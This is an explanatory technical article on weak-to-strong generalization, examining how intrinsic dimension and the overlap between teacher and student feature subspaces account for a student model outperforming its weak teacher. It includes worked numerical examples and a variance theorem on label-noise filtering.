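# Representation overlap and intrinsic dimension as explanations of weak-to-strong gains

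## Weak-to-strong training and the role of pretrained features

In weak-to-strong training, a machine-learning model (the student) learns a task from labels produced by a less capable model (the teacher). The student's only labels are the teacher's predictions, some of which are wrong. Even so, the student often becomes more accurate than the teacher, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. Researchers study it mainly as a stand-in for a problem in AI safety. If AI systems come to exceed human ability, people will be in the teacher's position and will have to supervise models whose work they cannot fully check.

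In one family of theories, weak-to-strong gains come from pretraining, the long first phase of training on general data such as web text or images. During pretraining, each model learns a set of features, which are numerical quantities that the network computes from an input and that later training can use. According to these theories, the student's advantage depends on how many feature dimensions each model uses for the task (its intrinsic dimension) and how much the two sets of features overlap.

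### The procedure and the puzzle

Suppose the task is to decide whether a film review is favourable. A developer has n reviews with correct labels and a larger pool of N unlabelled reviews. The developer first fine-tunes the weak pretrained model on the n labelled reviews, which means continuing its training on data from the task. The resulting model, called the teacher, then predicts a label for each of the N unlabelled reviews. These predictions are the weak labels. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the strong pretrained model on the N reviews paired with their weak labels to produce the student. The N reviews have to be new to the teacher because it may have memorised the labels of the reviews it trained on.

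Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced this set-up at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using pretrained models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. They split each language dataset in half, trained the teacher on one half and used its predictions on the other half as the student's labels. Across 22 language-classification datasets, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. On chess puzzles, recovery was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40% when teacher and student were similar in size. On reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person prefers, recovery was roughly 10%. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted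 the weak label, raised median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student. More recently, *Trust Functions* (2026) filters the labels instead. It trains a small network to predict, from the teacher's internal representation, which weak labels are correct, and gives the student only those rated most likely to be correct.

In the plain version, the student trains on every weak label with no such help, and the question is why it doesn't copy all of the teacher's mistakes. Training pushes the student to reproduce the teacher's predictions, and Burns and colleagues pointed out that with unlimited data, fitting the weak labels should end in perfect imitation and no improvement. In their experiments, student and teacher often agreed on a larger share of test inputs than the teacher got right, which can only happen if the student repeats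 some of the teacher's mistakes. But larger students repeated fewer of those mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them.

Better features are one of several possible explanations for weak-to-strong gains. The student might also stop training before it fits the teacher's errors, or a stronger penalty on large weights might keep it from fitting them. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, survey these explanations and add a case in which the student has no advantage over the teacher. Both use the same features and training rule, and both train until they converge. The student still has lower expected error when the number of weak labels is in an intermediate range, because it lacks signal with too few labels and fits the teacher's noise with too many. Gains therefore do not require better features, and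 a theory based on features probably explains only part of what happens in practice.

For language models, though, there is fairly direct evidence that pretraining matters a great deal. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 154 successive pretraining snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and used each as the student of a smaller teacher on two preference datasets. Early snapshots, such as the first 15 of Pythia, essentially failed to beat the teacher. Later ones succeeded, and the improvement then levelled off. The student's accuracy also tracked how well a linear classifier trained with correct labels could do on the same snapshot's features, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness dataset. This is good evidence that the student's own features matter, but because the comparison varied only the student,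 it does not show how those features relate to the teacher's.

### Four models and two measures

Researchers judge how well weak-to-strong training has worked by comparing the student with the teacher and two other models. The strong baseline is the strong model trained directly on the n correct labels that trained the teacher. The strong ceiling is the strong model trained on correct labels for the N inputs. These labels would not exist in a real application. The errors below are invented for illustration.

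| Model | Pretrained features | Training labels | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | weak | n correct labels | 0.30 |
| Student | strong | N weak labels | 0.22 |
| Strong baseline | strong | n correct labels | 0.25 |
| Strong ceiling | strong | N correct labels | 0.10 |

The gain is the teacher's error minus the student's, here 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08. Performance gap recovery (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced, divides the gain by the distance from the teacher to the ceiling:

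$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{teacher error} - \text{student error}}{\text{teacher error} - \text{ceiling error}} = \frac{0.08}{0.20} = 40\%.$$

A PGR of zero means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 100% means the student performs as well as it would have if trained on correct labels.

Both measures can mislead. If the ceiling's error were 0.14 instead of 0.10, PGR would rise to 50% even though the student had not changed. And a student with an error of 0.45, trained by a teacher with an error of 0.60, has a gain of 0.15. That is nearly twice the gain in the table, but this student makes about twice as many errors as the student in the table.

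The strong baseline bears on a more practical matter, namely whether the teacher was worth having. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, divide the baseline's error by the student's and call the result the outperforming ratio. In the table it is 0.25/0.22, or about 1.14. Below 1, the developer would have done better to train the strong model on the n correct labels and skip the teacher altogether. (Their ceiling also trains on the n labelled examples in addition to the N, which makes little difference when N is much the larger number.)

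### Fine-tuning as a projection

Fine-tuning a large network changes millions or billions of weights at once, and no one has an exact theory of where they end up. The feature-based theories make the problem tractable by freezing the features. Write φ(x) for the list of feature values that a pretrained model computes from an input x. Fine-tuning then leaves φ alone and chooses only a list of weights θ, one per feature, so that the model's prediction is the weighted sum φ(x)·θ. Dong and colleagues set up all four models in this way, and so do Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, for the teacher, the student and the ceiling. The labels are numbers and the error is the mean squared difference from the correct values. With $f_w$ for the fitted teacher and $\phi_s$ for the student's features, the student's weights minimise

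$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\phi_s(x_i)\cdot\theta - f_w(x_i)\big)^2,$$

usually with a small added penalty on the size of θ. The teacher's weights solve the same kind of problem with the weak model's features and the n correct labels.

The student's feature subspace is the set of all functions it can reach by varying θ. If there are more inputs than features, the student generally cannot match every weak label. Least squares then picks the function in the subspace nearest to the labels, which is their orthogonal projection onto the subspace. An example with two features and four inputs shows how this projection affects mistakes in the weak labels.

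| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's feature a | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Student's feature b | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Correct value | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Weak label | 5 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Student's prediction | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

The correct values equal 2a + b, so the student's features can express the task exactly and the ceiling's error is zero. The teacher is wrong on the first two inputs, by +2 and −2, so its mean squared error is 2. The student fits the weak labels with one weight per feature. Because a and b are orthogonal here and all their entries are 1 or −1, each weight is the average of label times feature: (5 − 1 + 1 + 3)/4 = 2 for a, and (5 + 1 − 1 + 3)/4 = 2 for b. The student predicts 2a + 2b, which is off by exactly 1 on every input, so its mean squared error is 1. The gain is 1 and PGR is 50%.

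Splitting the teacher's errors, (2, −2, 0, 0), into two patterns shows why. One is (1, −1, 1, −1), which is feature b itself. The other is (1, −1, −1, 1), which is orthogonal to both features. The student reproduces the first pattern in full but cannot produce the second at any setting of its weights. It fits the weak labels as closely as its features allow, without detecting any mistakes, and avoids half of the teacher's squared error because that half is in the second pattern. The student is more accurate than the teacher only on average, since it is wrong on inputs 3 and 4, where the teacher was right.

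Projection removes whatever lies outside the subspace, whether or not it is correct. If the correct values had contained some of the pattern (1, −1, −1, 1), the student would have lost that too. The strong model's pretraining therefore has to suit the task, and a small subspace does not help if the task does not fit inside it. The example also depends on having more inputs than features. With four independent features, the student could have matched all four weak labels, including the mistakes, and we would have to examine how its predictions on new inputs differ from the teacher's.

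### How far the features really stay frozen

In one common practice the frozen-feature description is exact. A linear probe is a linear layer trained on top of a network whose own weights do not change, and developers often use large pretrained models in this way. For full fine-tuning the theories rely on an approximation. If fine-tuning moves the weights only a little from their pretrained values $\theta_0$, then the network's output is close to

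$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0),$$

where the gradient ∇f lists how much the output would change for a small change in each weight. The expression is linear in the weights. The gradient, computed once at the pretrained model, then plays the part of φ(x), and the projection argument goes through with these gradient features.

Dong and colleagues and Xue and colleagues cite *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) for the claim that fine-tuning behaves like this, but its findings are more qualified. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They checked whether the linear formula described the result and whether the gradients stayed roughly constant. Eight of the 14 tasks passed consistently, under a lenient standard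 that counted the linear formula as adequate if it recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Most of the tasks that failed were not worded as natural fill-in-the-blank problems like those used in pretraining.

Other results are less favourable to the linear approximation. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, fine-tuned CLIP models, which learn from paired images and text, on eight image-classification tasks. When they put the fine-tuned weights into the linear formula, accuracy fell significantly at every model size they tried. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, observe that earlier researchers using the approximation had mostly assumed that the fine-tuned model stays close to the pretrained one. They show that penalising distance from the pretrained weights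 can produce the linear behaviour, though too strong a penalty may make the fine-tuned model worse.

In the original experiments by Burns and colleagues, linear probes trained with correct labels on the strong model's final layer averaged 72% accuracy, against 82% for full fine-tuning. That gap counts against treating the final layer as the whole of φ, but not against the linear approximation itself, since the gradients supply many more features than the final layer does. When they first fine-tuned the strong model on weak labels and then trained a probe with correct labels, the probe reached 78%, so weak-to-strong training had changed the final-layer features and made them better suited to the task. This result is harder to reconcile with the assumption that features stay frozen. That assumption holds by construction for linear probes, but for full fine-tuning it is a rough approximation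 whose quality varies with the task and the model.

### Bias and variance

Within the linear picture, a model's expected error is the sum of its variance and its bias, both averaged over test inputs. The n labels that train the teacher usually contain random noise, such as a careless annotation. If we redrew that noise many times, keeping all the inputs fixed, and repeated the whole procedure each time, the predictions on a given input would scatter around an average. The variance is the mean squared distance of the predictions from that average, and the bias is the squared distance of the average from the correct value. Many textbooks call this the squared bias, but Dong and colleagues use the shorter name.

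If the correct value for some input is 1.0 and two repetitions give predictions of 1.2 and 1.4, the average prediction is 1.3 and the squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09. Each prediction is 0.1 from the average, so the variance is 0.01. The mean squared error is (0.04 + 0.16)/2 = 0.10, which is the sum of the squared bias and the variance.

The definitions apply to both the teacher and the student, but label noise reaches the student only through the teacher. Noise in the n labels shifts the teacher's weights, which changes the weak labels and, in turn, the student's weights. All of the student's variance comes from this process. Additional correct labels for the teacher would reduce this variance but would not remove the teacher's approximation error. That error is the part of the teacher's bias that would remain even with unlimited clean data, because a linear layer cannot express a function outside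 its feature subspace.

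## Measuring the dimension of a representation and the overlap of two

Applying the feature-based theories to real models requires measuring the dimension of each model's feature subspace and the overlap between the two subspaces. Both are difficult to measure. Researchers use "intrinsic dimension" for several different quantities, which can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Overlap is defined more clearly, but one natural way of computing it gives a result that depends only on the sizes of the two models.

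### Counting directions by variance

The covariance matrix Σ of a model's D features, computed over the task's inputs, measures how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in feature space, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the features along one of those directions. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, which is the trace of Σ. If an eigenvalue is zero, the features never vary along that direction, so a linear layer can't use it to distinguish inputs.

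Dong and colleagues define the intrinsic dimension as the rank of Σ, the number of non-zero eigenvalues, which equals the dimension of the feature subspace. The eigenvalues of real models usually shrink fast without reaching zero, so in their image experiments Dong and colleagues use the smallest number of directions that together leave out less than 1% of the trace. In one example covered by their theory, Xue and colleagues instead divide the trace by the largest eigenvalue, which requires no cutoff. The table applies all three definitions to two invented models.

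| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 50, 30, 15, 4.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Rank | 6 | 3 |
| Directions needed for 99% of the trace | 4 | 3 |
| Trace divided by largest eigenvalue | 2 | 3 |

Model A has the higher dimension under the first two definitions and the lower one under the third. The choice of definition matters because an important factor in Dong and colleagues' theory is whether the student's dimension is lower than the teacher's.

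The second and third definitions also depend on the units of the features. If we stretch model A's first direction by a factor of 20, its eigenvalue rises from 50 to 20,000. That direction then accounts for 99.75% of the trace, and the 99% count falls from 4 to 1. But the rank is still 6, and a linear layer can still express the same functions, because it can undo the stretch by dividing one weight by 20. The rank is therefore the right count for plain least squares. With a penalty on large weights, the variances matter because using a low-variance direction requires large weights, which the penalty discourages. Dong and colleagues appeal to this effect when they treat the truncated count as the model's effective dimension.

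The ratio of trace to largest eigenvalue can also be far too high. In another of Xue and colleagues' examples, k features have variance 1 and a huge number of others have tiny variances that add up to σ², so the ratio is k + σ². With k = 5 and σ² = 1,000, the ratio is 1,005, although only five directions are strong and, in their theory, only those five affect predictions on new inputs.

All three numbers depend on the task's inputs but not on its labels. For a given set of reviews, the rank of Σ is the same whether the task is to predict sentiment or length, although Dong and colleagues informally describe intrinsic dimension as the size of the smallest feature subspace that can represent the task accurately.

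### Counting trainable parameters

An older definition does use the labels. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, asked how many adjustable numbers a network needs in order to learn a task. They froze the network's D initial weights $\theta_0$, drew a random D × d matrix P, and trained only the d numbers z in

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz.$$

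They then raised d until good solutions appeared. In their toy problem, 1,000 parameters fall into ten groups of 100, and the groups must sum to 1, 2, and so on up to 10. These sums impose ten constraints, which leaves 990 independent directions in which one can move from any solution without breaking them. Training in a random subspace first succeeded at d = 10.

For real networks, Li and colleagues set the threshold for success at 90% of the fully trained network's performance. With a 100% threshold, the measured intrinsic dimension varied widely with tiny changes in accuracy and could come close to D, the total number of weights. At the 90% threshold, a network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 trainable numbers to classify MNIST's handwritten digits. Across 20 networks for the same task, the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, while the number of weights varied by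 a factor of 24.

Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, turn this procedure into a geometric definition. Their intrinsic dimension is the smallest dimension at which a randomly placed plane is certain to meet the set of weights that solve the problem. If that set is flat, the intrinsic dimension is D minus the dimension of the set. Frozen features link this definition to the covariance ones. If their covariance has rank r, then D − r directions in weight space leave every prediction unchanged, so the weights that produce a given function exactly form a flat set of dimension D − r, and a random plane needs r dimensions to meet it. An exact solution therefore takes r parameters whatever the labels are, and the count depends on the task only when the 10% tolerance is allowed. Some tolerance is needed in any case, because Araya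 and colleagues prove that a bounded solution set always has intrinsic dimension D, however simple the problem. They point out that Li and colleagues' threshold in effect thickens the solution set.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to pretrained language models, using the pretrained weights as $\theta_0$ and reserving one trainable number per layer to scale that layer's changes. On MRPC, a paraphrase-detection dataset of about 3,700 sentence pairs, RoBERTa-Large needed only 207 trainable numbers to reach 90% of its full performance, and the smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608. On a much larger set of question pairs, the two models needed 774 and 8,030. They also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured it every 10,000 updates on six datasets, and the count fell as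 pretraining went on. Across existing models from eight families, those with more parameters tended to need fewer trainable numbers. Weaker models needed more even though the 90% standard should have favoured them, since it is relative to each model's own full performance (a model that reaches 60% accuracy has to get back to only 54%).

Dong and colleagues cite this work for the claim that the student's dimension is often lower than the teacher's. They also ran a newer, small test of the claim by measuring the parameter count for five models on SST-2, a dataset of sentiment in film reviews.

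| Model | Parameters | Trainable numbers for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Tiny | 4.4 million | 7,000 |
| BERT-Mini | 11.2 million | 8,500 |
| BERT-Small | 28.8 million | 8,000 |
| BERT-Medium | 41.4 million | 4,000 |
| Electra-base | 109.5 million | 700 |

The two largest models need the fewest, but the number does not fall steadily with size. Electra also differs from the others in pretraining method as well as size.

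The trend does not hold under the covariance definition, which Dong and colleagues' theorems use. On a dataset of face photographs, their 99% count rose with the size of the image network, from 194 for ResNet-18 to 522 for ResNet-50 and 589 for ResNet-152, although the two larger networks also have feature lists four times as long as ResNet-18's. The student, a CLIP model, had a count of 443, more than twice that of ResNet-18. A finding about trainable parameters is therefore weak grounds for assuming that a stronger model has a lower-rank covariance, and the ranks have to be checked for each pair of models.

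### Estimates based on nearest neighbours

A third approach treats a model's feature vectors as points on a curved surface, or manifold, and estimates the surface's dimension. A circle is one-dimensional by this measure, although its covariance has rank 2. Common estimators compare each point's distances to its nearest neighbours, because in high dimensions a point's two nearest neighbours tend to be almost equally far away.

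These estimates are unreliable for neural networks. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (AISTATS 2026), Schulte and Rügamer note that most network layers can stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. Such a layer cannot increase the dimension of a manifold, so the true dimension can only stay level or fall from one layer to the next. Yet the estimates rise through the early layers, both in image networks and in the language models Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. This rules out the usual defence that the estimates are too low but still valid for comparing layers. The estimates closely follow the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, which measures how evenly the variance spreads over linear directions.

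Schulte and Rügamer did not test the parameter count or the rank of the covariance, so their result is not evidence against either. If anything, it favours using the eigenvalues directly, since the nearest-neighbour estimates seem to measure them indirectly.

### Principal angles and overlap dimension

The student's and the teacher's feature subspaces have dimensions $d_s$ and $d_w$, respectively. Principal angles describe how the two subspaces lie relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle follows the same rule but uses only vectors perpendicular to the vectors that gave the earlier angles, until the smaller subspace has no directions left. An angle of 0° means the subspaces share a direction, and 90° means the remaining directions of one are perpendicular to those of the other.

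The overlap dimension is the sum of the squared cosines of these angles. If the columns of $V_s$ and $V_w$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, then

$$d_{s\wedge w} = \sum_i \cos^2\nu_i = \|V_s^\top V_w\|_F^2,$$

where $\nu_i$ are the principal angles and the squared Frobenius norm on the right adds up the squares of all the entries of the matrix. The result lies between zero and the smaller of $d_s$ and $d_w$.

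For an example in three dimensions, let the student's subspace be the horizontal plane, spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and let (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) span the teacher's. The planes share the direction (1, 0, 0), so the first angle is 0°. The second is the angle between (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has a cosine of 0.6 and is about 53°. In matrix form,

$$V_s^\top V_w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d_{s\wedge w} = 1^2 + 0.6^2 = 1.36.$$

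The squares measure how much of the teacher's two unit vectors remains when we project them onto the student's plane. The first keeps its full length, and the second shrinks to (0, 0.6, 0), whose squared length is 0.36, so 1.36 of the teacher's two dimensions remain. Fine-tuning on weak labels performs the same kind of projection, which is why this quantity appears in the theory.

In their introduction, Dong and colleagues write the overlap as a sum of cosines rather than squared cosines, and an appendix equates that sum with the squared norm. The two are equal only when every cosine is 0 or 1, so they differ in the example, where the cosines sum to 1.6. The slip does not affect their theorems, because the proofs use the squared norm throughout.

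### Comparing models through the same inputs

The formula assumes that both subspaces lie in one space with shared coordinates, but two real models do not share such a space. One may compute 768 features and the other 512, in which case the product $V_s^\top V_w$ is undefined. Even when the widths match, the 17th feature of one model has no particular connection to the 17th feature of the other. Shuffling a model's features does not change the functions it expresses, yet the formula could give a low overlap between the shuffled and original versions.

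We can compare the student and teacher by running both on the same N inputs. Each feature then becomes a list of N values, one per input, so the features of both models are vectors in the same N-dimensional space, even if the models have different widths. This lets us find the principal angles between the subspace spanned by the student's features and the one spanned by the teacher's. If we first subtract each feature's mean, the cosines of these angles are the canonical correlations. The first is the highest correlation between any weighted sum of the student's features and any weighted sum of the teacher's. Each later one is the highest correlation between sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier sums. The overlap dimension is the sum of the squared canonical correlations.

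The table shows the two student features from the earlier four-input example and three features of a teacher. The teacher's feature p equals the weak labels in that example, so this teacher could have produced those labels.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's feature a | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Student's feature b | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Teacher's feature p | 5 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
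| Teacher's feature q | −1 | 5 | −3 | −1 |
| Teacher's feature r | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |

The teacher's features span only two dimensions, since p + q is 4a and r is 3a. The first canonical correlation is therefore 1. The teacher's remaining direction is p − q = (6, −6, 2, −2), which is uncorrelated with a and has a correlation of 16/(√80 × 2) ≈ 0.894 with b. The overlap is 1 + 0.894² = 1.8. Rescaling the teacher's features, mixing them or adding further combinations of them would not change the overlap, because the subspace would stay the same.

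Dong and colleagues' theory also uses this quantity. They assume that each input corresponds to a single hidden vector γ, with uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, and that the two models' features are $\Sigma_s^{1/2}\gamma$ and $\Sigma_w^{1/2}\gamma$, which puts both models in the coordinates of γ. If we rescale each model's features to variance 1 along the directions in $V_s$ and $V_w$, the matrix of correlations between them is $V_s^\top V_w$, whose singular values are the canonical correlations.

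### The overlap to expect by chance

An overlap of 50 might be high or low, depending on how much two unrelated subspaces of the same sizes would share. To work this out, fix a subspace of dimension a in a space of D dimensions and choose coordinates so that it consists of the first a axes. Now draw a unit vector in a random direction. The squares of its D coordinates add up to 1 and by symmetry have equal averages, so each averages 1/D. The vector's projection onto the fixed subspace keeps a of these squares and has an average squared length of a/D. A random subspace of dimension b has b perpendicular unit vectors, each with a random direction of this kind, so the expected overlap is

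$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overlap}] = \frac{ab}{D}.$$

Two planes in three dimensions overlap by 4/3 ≈ 1.33 on average. The planes in the three-dimensional example, at 1.36, are about as closely related as two planes drawn at random, even though they share a whole line. (In three dimensions, any two planes through the origin do.)

When overlap is measured over N inputs, D is N, or N − 1 after subtracting the means. CLIP's subspace has 443 directions and ResNet-18's has 194, so the overlap expected by chance is about 3.6 over the 23,708 images in the face dataset, but would be about 86 over 1,000 images. If both models have more features than there are inputs, each can usually match any pattern of values across those inputs, and the overlap reaches its maximum even if the models have learned nothing in common. Measuring overlap therefore takes many more inputs than directions. The formula gives only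 a baseline for random subspaces. Two networks trained on photographs will probably share more than that, for instance because both respond to brightness.

Dong and colleagues instead handled different widths by placing a random rotation matrix Γ between the two sets of directions and computing $\|V_s^\top \Gamma V_w\|_F^2$. They reasoned that a random rotation preserves the essential information in each set. The rotation preserves the angles within one model's subspace but randomizes that subspace's position relative to the other model's. The expected result is therefore the chance value, $d_s d_w$ divided by one of the two feature widths (which one depends on how the rectangular matrix Γ is scaled), regardless of what the models have learned in common. The overlaps they report for the face images are all within 0.2% of $d_s d_w$ divided by the smaller width.

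### Variance and relevance to the task

Even a correctly measured overlap treats all directions in a subspace alike. Once a direction passes the 99% cutoff it counts in full, whether it carries half of a model's variance or a hundredth, while one just below the cutoff counts for nothing. For their analysis of penalised regression, Dong and colleagues replace the overlap dimension with a version weighted by variance,

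$$\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_s\Sigma_w) = \sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(v_i\cdot w_j)^2,$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the variances along the student's direction $v_i$ and the teacher's direction $w_j$. In the three-dimensional example, suppose that in both models the shared direction has variance 1 and the other has variance 0.1. The weighted overlap is 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.36 ≈ 1.00. If we swap the variances, it falls to 0.01 + 0.36 = 0.37, although the unweighted overlap is 1.36 in both cases. The principal kernels that Xue and colleagues use also retain the variances.

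Neither version uses the labels, so the overlap could be the same whether two models share the directions that separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones or only those that track review length. In the three-dimensional example, the overlap is 1.36 whatever the correct function is. If the function lies along (1, 0, 0), both models can express it exactly. If it lies along (0, 1, 0), the student can still express it exactly, but the teacher can capture only 36% of its variance. If it lies along (0, 0, 1), the teacher can capture 64% of the variance and the student none.

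## How the student filters out the teacher's label noise

A teacher trained on noisy labels learns some of the noise and reproduces it in its weak labels. Dong and colleagues calculate that the student inherits all of this noise in the directions shared by the teacher's and student's feature subspaces, however many weak labels there are. It inherits only a fraction $d_s/N$ of the noise in the teacher's other directions, where $d_s$ is the student's intrinsic dimension and $N$ is the number of weak labels. If both models can represent the task, a student whose features overlap little with the teacher's can therefore be far more accurate than the teacher.

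### The theorem

The theorem assumes frozen features and least squares with no penalty on large weights. Each of the n labels that train the teacher is the correct value plus independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ². The features have mean zero, and their covariance matrices have ranks of exactly $d_w$ for the teacher and $d_s$ for the student. The teacher's features are Gaussian, and n is greater than $d_w + 1$. For example, ResNet-152 has a dimension of 589 on the face dataset under the 99% count, so as a teacher it would need at least 591 labels. The theorem also assumes that the two models' approximation errors add up to much less than σ², so both models can express the task almost perfectly and most of the remaining error comes from noise.

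Writing o for the overlap dimension, the variances are

$$\text{teacher: } \frac{\sigma^2 d_w}{n-d_w-1}, \qquad \text{student: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n-d_w-1}\left[\,o + \frac{d_s}{N}(d_w-o)\right].$$

The difference between them is the part of the gain that comes from filtering noise:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n-d_w-1}\,(d_w-o)\left(1-\frac{d_s}{N}\right).$$

The gain is positive whenever the overlap is smaller than the teacher's dimension and there are more weak labels than student dimensions. It is also proportional to σ², so this mechanism contributes nothing if the teacher's training labels have no noise.

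### From noisy labels to the student's errors

Least squares gives the same predictions however we mix or rescale a model's features. We can therefore replace the teacher's features with $d_w$ uncorrelated features of variance 1, written $g_w(x)$, and the student's with $d_s$ such features.

The derivation starts with the teacher's weights. Let G be the matrix of the teacher's features on the n labelled inputs, and let z be the list of noise values in their labels. The noise shifts the teacher's weights by

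$$a = (G^\top G)^{-1}G^\top z,$$

and for a given set of inputs the covariance of this shift is $\sigma^2(G^\top G)^{-1}$. If the features were perfectly uncorrelated on those n inputs and each had variance 1 there, every weight would have an error variance of σ²/n. In a random sample, some combinations of features vary less than they should, and the data determine the weights on those combinations poorly. For Gaussian features the average of $(G^\top G)^{-1}$ has an exact value, which is the identity matrix divided by $n-d_w-1$. Each weight therefore has an error variance of

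$$v = \frac{\sigma^2}{n-d_w-1},$$

and the errors in different weights are uncorrelated. On a new input the noise changes the teacher's prediction by $g_w(x)\cdot a$. Since each feature has variance 1, each weight adds v to the variance of the prediction, and the total is $d_w v$.

Once the teacher is trained, the shift a is fixed, so a teacher that puts too much weight on some feature does so for all N inputs. The mistakes in the weak labels therefore follow a fixed pattern and, unlike independent random noise, would not average away with enough data. The student's error depends on how much of that pattern its own features can reproduce.

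We split each of the teacher's $d_w$ unit directions into its projection onto the student's subspace and a perpendicular remainder. The squared lengths of the projections add up to the overlap dimension $o$. The student can express the projections exactly, so least squares reproduces the teacher's errors along them. These errors add $o\,v$ to the student's variance, and a larger $N$ does not reduce this term.

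The squared lengths of the remainders add up to $d_w - o$. The student cannot match the remainders on all possible inputs, whatever its weights, but on a finite sample they correlate slightly with its features by chance. In the earlier four-input example, the pattern that the student could not produce was exactly perpendicular to its features, but on random inputs it would be only nearly perpendicular. Suppose a remainder is statistically independent of the student's features. Its values on the $N$ inputs then form a list of $N$ unrelated numbers, which the student projects onto a subspace with $d_s$ of the $N$ dimensions. The projection keeps $d_s/N$ of the squared length on average, by the same reasoning that gave the chance level of overlap. The remainders therefore contribute $(d_w-o)\,v\,d_s/N$, and adding the two contributions gives the theorem.

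### Independence and new inputs

The independence in the last step follows if the features of both models are jointly Gaussian, because such variables are independent whenever they are uncorrelated. But Dong and colleagues state the theorem for teacher features that are Gaussian and student features that need only be sub-gaussian, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as in a Gaussian distribution or rarer. In the proof, they infer independence from the remainder being perpendicular to the student's subspace, which guarantees only zero correlation.

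A counterexample shows the difference. Let the teacher's only feature t be Gaussian with variance 1. For each input, a fair coin flip determines whether the student's only feature is t or −t. The two features have zero correlation, so the overlap is zero and the formula predicts that the student will inherit 1/N of the teacher's noise. The student actually inherits about 3/N, because the two features are large on the same inputs, and those inputs have the most influence on the student's weight.

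The formula is off by a constant factor here, and the inherited noise still vanishes as N grows. The same is probably true for sub-gaussian features in general once N is well above $d_s$, though proving it would need an extra argument. The formula is therefore exact for jointly Gaussian features and a guide to how the variance scales for others.

The theorem also averages the student's squared error over the N inputs on which the student trained, but a developer would care about the error on new inputs. For jointly Gaussian features, repeating the calculation for new inputs changes the fraction $d_s/N$ to $d_s/(N-d_s-1)$. With a student dimension of 100 and 5,000 weak labels, the two fractions are nearly equal, at 0.0200 and 0.0204. With only 110 weak labels, they are 0.91 and 11.1, so the student would amplify the noise outside the shared directions about elevenfold on new inputs, while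 the theorem's formula gives a slight reduction. The formula is therefore safe to use for new inputs only when there are many more weak labels than student dimensions.

### A worked example

For example, a teacher might have dimension 200 and its student dimension 100, with 400 correct labels, 5,000 weak labels and a noise variance of 0.01. Each of the teacher's weights then has an error variance of 0.01/199, or about 0.00005. The bracket in the student's formula is 10 + 0.02 × 190 = 13.8 when the overlap is 10, and 90 + 0.02 × 110 = 92.2 when the overlap is 90. The strong baseline has variance $\sigma^2 d_s/(n-d_s-1)$. The strong ceiling has variance $\sigma^2 d_s/(n+N)$, because its labels for all 5,400 inputs contain the same kind of noise.

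| Variance | Overlap 10 | Overlap 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| Strong baseline | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| Student, from shared directions | 0.0005 | 0.0045 |
| Student, from other directions | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Student, total | 0.0007 | 0.0046 |
| Strong ceiling | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

The student beats the teacher with an overlap of either 10 or 90, but it beats the baseline only with an overlap of 10. The outperforming ratio (baseline error divided by student error) is about 4.8 with an overlap of 10 and 0.72 with an overlap of 90, where the developer would do better without the teacher.

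If approximation errors are negligible, a simple lower bound for PGR follows from setting the ceiling's error to zero:

$$\text{PGR} \ge 1-\frac{o+(d_s/N)(d_w-o)}{d_w}.$$

This gives about 0.93 for an overlap of 10 and 0.54 for an overlap of 90. The exact values from the table's formulas are 0.95 and 0.55, so the bound is tight here.

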